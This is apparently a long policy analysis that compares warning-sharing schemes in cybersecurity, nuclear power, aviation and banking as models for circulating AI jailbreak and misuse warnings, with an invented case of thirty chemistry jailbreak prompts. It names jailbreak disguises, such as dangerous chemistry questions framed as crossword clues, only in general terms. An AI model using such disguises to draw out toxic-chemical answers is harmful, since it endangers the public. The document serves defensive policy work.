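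Britain's NCSC runs a similar but automated service, Early Warning, which is free. Organisations sign up by giving details of their systems. The NCSC collects feeds of malicious activity and security weaknesses from trusted sources, some of which are not available elsewhere. It then emails each organisation tailored alerts, according to *Could Early Warning from NCSC Help Your Defences Against Cyber Threats?* (2026), written by the accountancy firm Jerroms for its clients. If a feed shows a dental practice's server contacting a criminal network, the practice gets an email about that server.

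According to HSToday's report on the NCSC's 2025 annual review, 13,178 organisations had enrolled in the service, which had sent 316,343 alerts, or about 24 per organisation. The figures don't show how many recipients opened an alert or fixed anything. Enrolment is also low for a free service open to every organisation in the country, and ministers have been trying to raise it. In October 2025 they wrote to ask the chief executives and chairs of Britain's largest listed companies to register, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. In 2026 the government made registration one of three promises in a voluntary cybersecurity pledge.

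### How ISACs pass warnings on

An ISAC can connect to AIS once and pass what it receives to all its members, so the fall to 105 connected organisations overstates how many readers the government lost. The ISAC can also add advice for its members. Suppose CISA warns that hackers are attacking a certain make of infusion pump. Health-ISAC, which serves hospitals and drug companies, could tell its members not to restart the pump while it is treating a patient, and suggest disconnecting it from the network until they can restart it.

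Banks have a similar body, FS-ISAC. The US Treasury also has a warning designed for finance, the Cyber Threat Intelligence & Indicators Notice, which appears in a review by Treasury OIG (2026). Members of both ISACs can afford to pay for them, but there is little public evidence on how quickly either ISAC relays a government warning or what its members then do. Their good reputation therefore rests mostly on companies continuing to pay.

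Much more is known about the Multi-State ISAC, because it lost its federal funding. It dates from the early 2000s and began receiving federal support in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). That support let it monitor members' networks free of charge from a 24-hour security centre. In 2025 CISA ended a $10 million partnership with the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the non-profit that runs the ISAC. CIS paid for the affected services for some months, then began charging for membership when the remaining federal funding ended on 30 September 2025, according to its *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ*.

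The ISAC had 18,574 members, including every state, on the day the funding ended. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* reports that it had 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a loss of about 70 per cent. Only 21 states remained. More than half of the other members belonged because their state had bought a membership covering all its localities. The fee for members with budgets under $25 million is due to rise by $500, to $1,495 a year. Many towns couldn't afford the fees, though that sum is small compared with the cost of a ransomware attack, and some states had already passed their budgets. A CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency had "nothing new" coming soon to replace the free services.

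*Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, published by CIS, calls the effect on CIS's threat intelligence "minimal overall" and in some respects positive, because the organization had been adding other sources since 2020. CIS has a reason to play down the effect, since it needs to persuade members that the fee is worth paying, but it may well be right. Even so, the counties that left no longer receive this intelligence, and they are likely to include those least able to find it elsewhere.

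These events support both sides of the argument over who should run a channel for AI. A government paid to make membership free and reached thousands of places that a paid subscription would not have reached, but it withdrew the money within a year. The independent body survived because it could charge for membership. OpenAI or Google could easily afford such a fee, but a three-person company that builds a homework app might decide not to join.

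### The EU's duty to reply

European law goes further than American law by requiring authorities to respond to companies that report incidents. The EU's NIS2 directive covers essential services such as energy, hospitals and cloud computing. Under Article 23, a company that suffers a significant incident must send its national CSIRT or another competent authority an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The authority must respond without undue delay, and where possible within 24 hours of receiving the early warning. It must give initial feedback on the incident and, if the company asks, guidance on how to limit the damage. The company can also request technical help.

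A hospital in Lyon that reports an intruder in its patient records at 9 a.m. should therefore hear back by 9 a.m. the next day. But the deadline applies only "where possible", which gives an overloaded CSIRT plenty of room to miss it, and a two-line acknowledgement with a general remark about passwords might count as initial feedback. There seem to be no EU-wide figures on how often CSIRTs meet the deadline or whether companies find the responses useful. The AI Act gives developers no such right to a response, and the rule is a good model for a law on AI incidents, though it is still untested.

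Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital parts to report severe incidents and any flaws that attackers are using. They report through a central website, the Single Reporting Platform, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, operates. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, a manufacturer reports once and the platform sends the report to the appropriate authorities. A maker of smart locks in Milan would report to Italy's computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which shares the report with CSIRTs in the other countries where the locks are on sale. The manufacturer is responsible for warning the people who bought the locks, but if it fails to do so in time, a CSIRT may warn them instead.

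The platform opened on schedule, but ENISA published its web address only the day before, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. ComplexDiscovery found that manufacturers would have to fill in every report by hand, because other software can't connect to the platform, and that the platform's 72-hour clock can mark a report as late before the time is up. The platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports, so a researcher or company must report a near miss another way. A final report, which is likely to contain the most useful lessons, reaches other countries only if the first CSIRT forwards it manually, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

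Three months is too short to judge the results, and no usage figures appear to be public. So far ENISA has built a way for reports to reach many authorities at once, which is a necessary step towards warning other manufacturers. Whether the CSIRTs go on to warn them will depend largely on their staff, because the system automates little of that work.

### Which warnings people acted on

| Programme | Context | Speed | Relevance to the recipient | Action |
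|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | Often missing in 2022; scores added since | Near real time | Hard to sort by industry | Block an address, if the recipient trusts the data |
| KEV catalogue | Confirmed attacks on a named product | Often months after the flaw became public | Recipient checks its own software | Install a patch or follow other instructions by a set date |
| Pre-ransomware notifications | Signs of an intruder in the recipient's network | In the hours or days before files are locked | Written for one organisation | Specific steps, explained by field staff |
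| NCSC Early Warning | Activity or weakness linked to the recipient's systems | Depends on outside feeds | Matched to details the recipient registered | Check the system named |

AIS is the fastest of the four and has the worst record. The KEV catalogue is the list security teams follow, even though its flaws with a three-week deadline had typically been public for ten months before CISA listed them. Speed matters most when the attacker is already inside the recipient's network. For most other warnings, it seems worth taking a day to check the facts and write down what to do.

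Relevance may matter even more. Participants told CISA that they could handle the number of indicators in AIS but struggled to pick out the ones meant for their industry. Some had to choose among indicators because their security devices could store only a limited number, and a few preferred to ignore the unsorted data. The pre-ransomware calls avoid this problem because the recipient knows at once that the warning is about its own network.

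A clear action helps partly because an overworked manager can delegate it. A junior technician can follow an instruction like "Install this update by the 24th", but someone has to research an unexplained network address before acting on it.

None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment. AIS might have kept more participants if CISA had continued to promote it, even without better data, and pre-ransomware notifications may prevent less than CISA hopes. But the complaints about AIS were consistent across several reviews, and CISA accepted them. An agency that starts sending bulletins to AI developers would be wise to begin with a few that it has checked and explained before trying to send them in large numbers.

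A channel for sharing AI threats should also avoid relying on one source. When a single agency left AIS, the federal collection shrank by 99 per cent. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. A channel that depended on their reports could lose much of its information if one of them fell out with the government, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

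The KEV catalogue would be the obvious model for a list of jailbreaks, but its third condition would be hard to meet. CISA lists a flaw only if there is a remedy, usually a patch from the manufacturer that every customer can install. Jailbreaks often have no such remedy. Each developer has to build its own defence and decide how many harmless requests it is willing to block, and the tests on Llama 8B showed how large that number can be. An authority that waited for a definite fix might never list the most serious jailbreaks.

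It is also harder to confirm that a jailbreak has been fixed. A technician can check that a mail server has a patch by looking up its version number, but a developer can only show that a jailbreak now fails in most of the developer's tests, and an attacker may still get through later with different wording. A deadline for fixing a jailbreak would therefore need a target that both sides can measure, such as blocking 99 per cent of a set of new variants while still answering nearly all of a matching set of harmless requests.

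Developers have it easier in other ways. Many of the delays in Bitsight's data occur because thousands of separate organisations must each find and update their own machines. A developer that runs its model on its own servers avoids that step. With so few developers to warn, an authority could also phone each one and talk through the details, as CISA's field staff do with a school district.

Open-weight models are much closer to old software. Heartbleed, a flaw in the code that protects web traffic, became public in 2014, and a patch was available at once. Bitsight was still finding vulnerable machines in 2023, and their owners met CISA's deadline less than 1 per cent of the time. Copies of a downloaded model could stay in use for just as long. They could also be harder to find, because Bitsight detects Heartbleed by scanning the internet, and such a scan can't reach a model running on an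 offline laptop.

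## How nuclear, aviation and financial regulators send warnings back

CISA and the NCSC have little power to punish the companies they warn. The EU's AI Office receives incident reports from AI developers and can also fine them. For decades, regulators of nuclear power, aviation and banking have likewise received reports from companies they can punish. In nuclear power and aviation, warnings began to move properly between companies only after a disaster, and in both cases another crew had already survived almost the same mistake.

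### The mishap before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that carried heat away from its reactor. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened to release some of it, but the valve stuck open and the reactor kept losing cooling water. A gauge showed the water level rising, which made it look as if there was too much water, so the operators turned off the emergency cooling. Luckily, conditions at the plant kept this from causing a serious accident.

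A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, realised that the next plant might not be so lucky and wrote a memo urging that operators get clear instructions. No new instructions followed. Thirteen months after the memo, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same supplier. The operators there also turned off the emergency cooling, and the reactor suffered severe damage. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the event would have been fairly minor if they had left the cooling on. Little radiation escaped, but the Commission estimated the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

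Like the supplier, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had failed to follow through on warnings. Some of its own staff had warned that operators might respond wrongly to small leaks. The President's Commission called this failure a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised a problem and studied it for a while, but the lessons never reached "those individuals and agencies that most need to know about them". Engineers and regulators had also focused on the sudden break of a huge pipe, so a stuck valve seemed unimportant. The American AI laws have a similar gap, because an event like Davis-Besse, which hurt nobody, would usually fall below their reporting thresholds.

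The NRC could already warn other plants, since its list of bulletins goes back to 1971. But nobody there had the job of studying a mishap at one plant and deciding which others needed to hear about it. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to analyse operating data from every plant. In the same year, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends lessons from one plant to the rest and visits plants to check whether they have acted on them. The Frontier Model Forum also passes warnings between competitors, but it has not announced any such visits.

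### Notices that need no reply and bulletins that do

The NRC sends several kinds of notice to the companies that run reactors, and they differ mainly in what the recipient has to do.

| Notice | Typical subject | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | A recent event at a plant, or new research | Decide whether it applies; no reply needed |
| Generic letter | A technical problem that can wait for public comment | Reply in writing |
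| Bulletin | A significant and urgent problem, with no wait for public comment | Reply in writing |

If a pump fails at one plant because of an unusual kind of corrosion, an information notice lets engineers elsewhere check whether they have the same pump. If the corrosion could soon disable emergency cooling at twenty plants, the NRC can send a bulletin and find out within weeks what each plant has done.

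NRC training slides explain that a bulletin may request actions, such as repairs, but may not require them. Recipients must answer, though, under a rule that lets the NRC demand a response from anyone with a reactor licence. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the NRC can use its other powers, including a formal order.

This arrangement would suit jailbreaks because it can work before anyone has a fix. An authority could require each developer to test a set of prompts, report how many worked and explain what it intends to do. Each developer would design its own fix. In the invented example of Alder, the testing body would get twelve answers, including from companies that would rather not admit their model failed. AI developers don't hold licences, so a legislature would probably have to create this power, although New York's new office might achieve part of this by adding reporting requirements.

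Regulators can easily overuse the power to demand answers. In a paper on its notices, NRC (1999) recorded complaints that it invoked the rule regardless of how much a problem mattered, which made routine questions seem urgent. Some people also couldn't tell a bulletin from a generic letter. Bulletins and generic letters have both since become rare. When the NRC last updated its list of bulletins, in March 2024, the newest dated from 2012, and its *Generic Letters* page shows none from 2017 to 2022. Reactors may have had fewer new problems, or INPO and informal talks may have dealt with them. Either way, a plant manager who receives a bulletin today is unlikely to mistake it for a routine message.

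### How NASA came to collect pilots' mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines.

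Connell (2016) adds in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had also heard about the near miss. If so, the failure resembled the one at Three Mile Island, because the regulator had the warning but didn't get it to the people flying the same route.

The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975. The FAA can suspend pilots' licences, and it recognised that this would discourage them from admitting mistakes such as flying too low, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. It therefore asked NASA, which understood flying and had no power over pilots, to act as a third party. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. The FAA still provides funding, while NASA pays for the director to help keep the system independent.

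Suppose a pilot turns onto the wrong taxiway because a painted sign has faded. The pilot can send NASA a report, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

- Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days. They may phone the pilot with questions.
- If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their reports.
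- They remove anything that could identify the pilot or the airline.
- NASA returns the part of the form with the pilot's name on it, as proof that the pilot reported, and destroys the original report.
- If the sign is still a danger, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as the airport. Urgent alerts go out as "alert bulletins" and the rest as "For Your Information" notices.

The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. If the FAA learns of a wrong turn from the control tower, it may still record a violation, but the pilot can keep flying by showing the returned slip as proof of the report.

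The FAA's safety offices receive every alert, so the regulator learns about the faded sign without learning who was confused by it. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and a public database of anonymous reports, so pilots at other airlines can learn about hazards like the one near Dulles.

### Do the alerts lead to action?

In fifty years NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures. NASA's analysts read every report but forward very few, which is almost the opposite of how CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing works.

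In its first quarter, NASA's reporting system sent out 130 alert bulletins and received 108 responses, and the recipients were taking action on 70 of them, according to the summary of *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Connell reports that NASA issued 2,212 alerts from 2006 to 2015 and received 939 responses.

| What the recipient answered | Share of the 939 responses |
|---|---|
| It had acted because of the alert | 21% |
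| It had begun to act because of the alert | 11% |
| It was already acting before the alert arrived | 15% |
| It was investigating | 5% |
| It agreed with the facts but saw no problem, or could not solve it | 10% |
| It disputed the facts | 22% |
| The alert contained too little information | 12% |
| The matter was outside its responsibility, or needed no response | 4% |

About 300 responses credited the alert with prompting action. If each concerned a different alert, roughly one alert in seven had a documented effect. The true share could be higher, since some recipients may have fixed the problem without writing back, or lower, since several recipients can answer the same alert. These figures are still better than those CISA or the NCSC has published for most of their warnings, because NASA recorded what recipients did as well as what it sent.

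About a third of the responses disputed the facts or asked for more detail. This is probably one of the drawbacks of anonymity, because an airport manager who doubts a report can't talk to the pilot who wrote it.

Many of the fixes are small. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint and enlarge an X marking pavement that pilots must not use, and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert that year led the FAA to correct a chart that showed the wrong direction for aircraft to circle while waiting to land. Occasionally an alert concerns a more serious hazard. NASA says one about an oscillating aircraft wing contributed to action by the FAA.

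However, nobody has to act on an alert. Connell, who directed the programme, told the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* column that "we stay away from enforcement or corrective action or follow-up." That distance encourages pilots to report their own mistakes, but it also means that NASA, unlike the NRC, can't require a reply. In American aviation, the FAA fills this gap. If an airport ignores NASA's alert about a dangerous sign, the FAA has the same alert and can use its own powers.

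Anonymity would be much harder to provide in an AI version of aviation's reporting system. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, but only a few companies train the most capable models. In June 2026, a report about a chatbot that passes blocked requests to a weaker model would have identified Anthropic even without naming it. Anonymity would work better for the thousands of deployers. It could also protect an engineer who reports a danger, even if everybody can guess the engineer's employer.

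### What American banks hear back

Banks report on their customers rather than on their own accidents, so they are a closer model for reporting misuse of AI. If a shop that sells a few sandwiches a day deposits $9,000 in cash every morning, its bank has to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN lets police and other agencies search the reports. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year. FinCEN also punishes banks that break the rules, and imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in the same period.

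FinCEN sends warnings back in two main ways. The first is a public alert, advisory or notice about one type of crime. It published ten of these in fiscal 2025. They may list "red flags", signs that should make a bank look more closely. In November 2024, for example, FinCEN warned banks about criminals who use deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, video or audio of people. A red flag for that kind of fraud might be a new customer whose face blurs at the edges during a video identity check. One red flag rarely proves anything, but banks can train staff to spot red flags or build them into their software. In the terms used for AI threats, red flags are misuse patterns.

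The second way is a confidential request under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act. According to its fact sheet, FinCEN posts a list of people and companies on a secure website every two weeks and notifies the banks' designated contacts. Before FinCEN lists a name, the police or another agency must certify that credible evidence links it to money laundering or terrorism. Each bank then has two weeks to search its accounts for the past 12 months and other transactions for the past six, and report any match. A match is only a lead, so investigators still need a subpoena or similar legal process to get the bank's documents.

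In fiscal 2025 FinCEN sent 1,065 of these requests, covering 6,883 suspects, to 13,887 institutions. It got 64,259 matches, or about 60 per request. FinCEN has kept up that pace since. It had processed 8,125 requests by September 2025 and 9,091 by June 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026).

Hersman's proposed AI center would need a very similar system, because each developer would have to search its own logs for a name, such as that of the front company with the fermenters. Thousands of companies already run such searches every two weeks under Section 314(a). The searches would probably work less well for AI, because banks must verify their customers' identities, while many AI services require little more than an email address and a payment card. A developer also can't search for someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

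FinCEN tells banks not to reply if they find nothing. This avoids thousands of pointless messages, but it means that FinCEN can't distinguish a bank that searched carefully from one that forgot to look. Because there are only a dozen AI developers, an authority could easily ask each of them to reply even if it finds nothing.

### Why banks still don't know which reports helped

Banks have complained for years that they rarely find out whether their reports on suspicious activity were useful. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) that FinCEN and the police gave relatively few banks feedback on their own reports, and did so irregularly. Industry groups told the auditors that the reports took a lot of work and that banks wanted more of this feedback.

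Congress responded in 2021 with a law requiring FinCEN to tell each bank, as far as practicable, which of its reports had proved useful, and requiring the Justice Department to produce yearly statistics on how agencies used the reports. GAO checked again in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) and found that the Justice Department's first report lacked the required statistics. Most agencies didn't track which reports they used. Investigators might read more than a hundred for one case, and nobody had defined what counted as "using" one. Secrecy rules also discourage prosecutors from mentioning the reports in court, so there was no easy record of their use.

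Congress also gave FinCEN no extra money for the office it had authorised to talk to banks, and FinCEN said it had too many banks to brief individually. In 2024 GAO was still asking for better information about whether federal efforts against money laundering worked (*Anti-Money Laundering*, 2024).

One form of individual feedback is a letter to banks whose reports helped with cases that police nominate for an annual award. In fiscal 2025, 1,414 of the about 335,000 institutions that file reports of some kind (0.4 per cent) had contributed to such cases. FinCEN also surveyed investigators and officials who search the reports, but not banks, and 91 per cent of those who answered found the reports valuable for detecting and deterring crime.

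The lesson for AI is that an authority needs more than a legal duty to give feedback. It also has to record what it does with each report from the beginning, while there are few of them, because reconstructing that from four million files would be much harder. California and New York will probably receive a handful of AI incident reports a year, so an official could note on each one whom it helped and tell the developer.

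### Britain's joint taskforce

Britain brought bank staff into investigations. In 2015 the National Crime Agency (NCA), the national police body for organised crime, piloted the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce with other public bodies and a small number of financial companies. Police can tell members about a suspect, members can share what they know, and together they work out how the money moves. The NCA's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships* (2025) reports that membership grew from 12 organisations to over 200, and that the partnership had identified more than 10,000 criminal accounts and helped publish over 100 alerts.

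In 2025/26 it contributed directly or indirectly to 105 arrests and the discovery of 1,638 new accounts linked to crime, according to the National Economic Crime Centre's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*. The centre, which is part of the NCA, also issued 13 alerts to industry that year. One described how criminals add stolen bank cards to the payment apps on their phones. An expert on loan from Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, led the work on that alert, and trade associations and other regulators contributed. This is a good way to write a warning because the people who have to use it can point out what is missing before it goes out.

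In a newer project, Data Fusion, eight large banks provide data, and five of them have lent staff to a joint team inside the NCA. Since July 2025 the team has sent more than 100 pieces of intelligence to law enforcement and more than 50 to banks, which used them to review and adjust their defences. Few other systems publish such figures.

The arrest figures may overstate the project's effect, because the police might have caught some of these people anyway, and the centre doesn't estimate how many. The figures also don't measure how much crime the alerts prevented. But banks have kept lending staff to the project even though it costs them money, which suggests they benefit from it.

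Hersman's plan to have AI companies lend staff to her center resembles this arrangement. It would suit the largest developers, which can spare a biologist for six months, but a start-up with eight employees could only receive the alerts because it couldn't spare anyone.

### The feedback clause in EU financial law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to report major computer failures and cyberattacks. Under Article 22, as reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 3 Article 22*, the authority must acknowledge each report and "may, where feasible" give timely feedback, in particular anonymised intelligence on similar threats. If a bank in Lisbon reports an attack on its payment system, the authority must acknowledge the report but can choose whether to tell the bank that two banks in Spain suffered the same attack. NIS2 makes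 initial feedback compulsory.

*Article 22, Supervisory Feedback, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* sets a firmer rule. The three European supervisory authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and financial markets, must publish an anonymised yearly report and "shall issue warnings". Their first report, published on 3 June 2026, covers 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026) notes that about a third of that year's major incidents affected more than one country. Almost a third began with a failure at another company, such as a technology supplier.

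A report like this helps supervisors decide what to inspect, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. An incident from January 2025 appeared in it 17 months later, as part of a total. The authorities also found that countries and industries still report incidents differently, which makes it harder to spot the same attack in two places. California's and New York's yearly reports will probably have the same limits, especially because the two states use different deadlines.

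The finding about suppliers is more useful for AI. If forty banks rely on one cloud provider and it fails, the first bank to report can save the others time, provided the authority passes the news on. Deployers that build on the same AI model can help each other in the same way.

### Would these systems work for AI?

All these systems depend on knowing whom to warn. The United States had 72 working reactors in 1979, each with a licence and an owner, and FinCEN keeps more than 20,000 named contacts for its 314(a) requests. The leading AI developers are easier to reach than either group, and New York will soon require the large ones to register contacts. Deployers are harder to reach because they come and go, and nobody has a full list of them. An authority could publish general advice for them, as FinCEN does for small businesses, but it couldn't safely publish a working jailbreak.

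A warning must also apply to the recipient's own system. The lesson of Davis-Besse applied at Three Mile Island because both plants had the same make of reactor, and it would have stayed useful for years. AI models have less in common. A jailbreak of one company's model may not work on another's, and either company could replace its model within months. AI therefore meets this condition only partly, and best among deployers that use the same model. Developers would usually have to test a warning to find out whether it applied to them. This is another reason to copy the NRC's requirement that recipients reply, since the replies would show the authority how far the problem had spread.

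The AI industry most clearly lacks an intermediary that everyone trusts. Pilots had NASA, and the nuclear industry had INPO, which it owned. The UK AI Security Institute is closest to NASA's position, since it has technical experts and no power to fine developers, but it relies on companies to let it test their models and has no duty to warn other companies. CAISI has similar expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered the export controls on Fable. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members. Any of the three could take on the role, though the Forum would have to admit many more companies, and CAISI would need a promise like the one the FAA gave pilots.

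## Keeping bulletins secret while reaching those who need them

The sender of a bulletin has to decide how much detail to include. In the invented example from April 2027, the testing body sent twelve developers thirty prompts that got models to answer dangerous questions about toxic chemicals. A leak of that file would give strangers a working attack. The testers could instead have written only "look out for disguised chemistry questions", which would be safe to leak. But Alder couldn't have tested its model with that sentence, and the group using the jailbreak would have kept getting answers.

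### The suspected leak from Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has faced this problem with software flaws. In 2008 it set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which tells security companies about flaws in Microsoft products before the patches come out, so that they can prepare defences for their customers. The program gives most members 24 hours' notice and a smaller vetted group up to two weeks, according to The Wire China (2025). Some notices have included sample code that exploits the flaw.

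MAPP members received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025 about a flaw in SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. The dates come from Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. ProPublica reports that Microsoft found Chinese hackers had begun exploiting SharePoint by 7 July, the day before it released a patch. Childs thought the most likely explanation was that "someone in the MAPP program used that information to create the exploits".

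The timing doesn't prove a leak, because the hackers could have found the flaw themselves. If a member did leak it, that member may well have been one of the companies Microsoft trusted most, because a company that first heard about the flaw on 7 July would have had only hours to write an exploit. Microsoft had earlier expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement, according to CryptoRank.

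Microsoft kept the programme but changed what some members receive. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that companies in countries, including China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government now get a general written description without the exploit code. The change affects many members, since roughly one in six was Chinese.

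Describing a vulnerability without publishing the exploit is a sensible compromise for software, because an attacker who reads the description still has to write the exploit. It would work less well for jailbreaks. If a bulletin explains that models answer dangerous questions disguised as crossword clues, a reader can write such a clue in five minutes.

No leak from the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement appears to have become public. This is only mildly reassuring, since the agreement has six members and is less than two years old. A leaked prompt also doesn't show who leaked it. An authority could word the prompt slightly differently for each recipient, so that a leaked copy would show which recipient it came from.

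### Traffic Light Protocol labels

Cybersecurity teams commonly mark sensitive warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass a document on. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by an international association of incident response teams, defines four labels, one of which has a stricter version:

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only, such as the people in a meeting.
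- **TLP:AMBER** lets recipients share within their organisation and with its clients, if those people need to know. **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** leaves out the clients.
- **TLP:GREEN** lets recipients share with their community, but not on public channels.
- **TLP:CLEAR** lets anyone share with anyone.

The best fit for the April bulletin is AMBER+STRICT with an added line limiting the file to safeguards staff, which FIRST's rules allow. RED would be too restrictive, because an engineer who received the prompts couldn't show them to the colleague who trains the classifier. GREEN would allow far too much sharing, because unless the sender defines the community, recipients can pass the file to anyone in cybersecurity.

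The twelve developers could still discuss the bulletin with one another, because CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) allows recipients of the same document to discuss it whatever its label. They need to know who else has it, so the bulletin should list its recipients.

Labels can also keep a warning from people who need it. An organisation that pays an outside firm for its security needs the sender's permission to show that firm an AMBER document. A start-up with no security staff could therefore receive a warning and be unable to give it to the only people who could use it. The sender can avoid this by adding a sentence that permits this sharing. The managers of a sharing group such as an ISAC can pass AMBER information to members, but must ask the sender before passing on anything marked AMBER+STRICT.

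A company may use AMBER+STRICT information to protect others without showing it to them. CISA gives the example of a company protecting its subsidiaries. In the same way, Alder could patch its classifier for every app built on its model without sending the prompts to the apps' owners.

TLP isn't legally binding, so all of this depends on good faith. TLP also doesn't override other laws, so marking a document AMBER can't make it legal to send weapons information abroad. Because TLP doesn't cover encryption or licensing, a recipient could follow the label while keeping the prompts in an unprotected folder and using them to train a better chemistry model. The Frontier Model Forum addresses the risk of such training by listing nine permitted uses, and an authority would need similar terms.

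### Tear lines, briefings and clearances

Intelligence agencies have other tools for secrets that a colour label can't protect, such as the tear line. This is the point in a classified report below which the writers have removed secrets so that people without a security clearance can read the text. Suppose the tip about the group in April came from a man who repairs its computers. Above the line, the report might include his account of seeing three members use a chatbot on 28 March. Below it, the report might contain only the information that a group is using the jailbreak and registers accounts with a certain email domain. Alder can search for the domain without knowing that the repairman exists.

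Someone who reads only the lower part can't judge how good the evidence is. Alder might reasonably hesitate to suspend forty customers over one unexplained sentence. Suspending them could also expose the informant. If twelve companies close the group's accounts on the same afternoon, its members will ask who knew about the accounts.

An employee with a security clearance could read the whole report, but few company employees will have clearances. Hersman proposes single-topic briefings, where an Alder chemist might hear why the agency is worried about one ingredient and then check whether the classifier covers it. She would have to ask her colleagues to block certain questions without telling them why.

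Such briefings work best when one senior person has to make one decision. Amodei faced a decision like that in June 2026, and an hour with an NSA analyst could have helped him a great deal. A briefing is much less useful to a team spending two weeks rebuilding a classifier, because everyone on the team needs the facts.

Hersman also wants "time-driven downgrading", which lowers a document's secrecy on a date set in advance. For the April bulletin, the prompts might stay with the twelve developers, while deployers get a description of the technique after a month and the public gets a summary after six. This prevents files from staying secret just because nobody remembered to review them. It suits jailbreaks that developers can patch, but not the informant's name, which may need protection for decades.

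### Sending a defence instead of the prompts

The testing body could also train a classifier on the thirty prompts and send developers only the classifier. Alder could then screen its traffic without anyone there seeing a prompt. This is better than sending a digital fingerprint of each prompt, which stops matching as soon as the group changes a word. It's also safer than sending imitations like those Peng and colleagues generated, because an imitation reveals the trick as clearly as the original.

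A thief could run a finished classifier on a private computer and try thousands of prompts until some got past it. The testers would also have trained it without Alder's traffic, so they wouldn't know how many of Alder's customers it would block by mistake. Alder would need to try it on harmless requests before using it.

Alder couldn't use the classifier to find out whether its model was vulnerable. For that, the testing body could run the thirty prompts on Alder's model and report that eleven worked. Alder would have to give the testers access, and it would learn less than if it had seen the prompts, but the file would stay with the testing body.

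Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest something in between, a clearinghouse that would securely host shared data for training classifiers. Developers could perhaps train on its computers and take away only the results. But as with Gold Eagle, one break-in could expose the whole collection. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that attackers might target federal systems that hold sensitive details of models alongside data on cyber threats. The administration launched Gold Eagle without specifying how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

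### Who should receive what

These tools make it possible to send different people different parts of the same warning. For the April jailbreak, an American authority might divide it like this:

| Recipient | What to send | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| A leading US developer, such as Alder | The thirty prompts, the email domain, and how the testers judged the severity | The informant, except from cleared staff who need to know |
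| Its foreign staff | Prompts with the same disguise around harmless questions | Chemical details that export law may control |
| A start-up with its own model | An offer to test the model, and a ready-made classifier | The prompts, unless the model proves dangerous |
| A hospital that uses Alder's model | Notice that the chemistry filter has changed, and whom to call about mistakes | The prompts, the technique and the domain |
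| An open-weight developer | The prompts, for a few named staff, and a request for a patched version | The informant |
| A Chinese developer | A general warning and a suggested defence | The prompts, the disguise and the domain |

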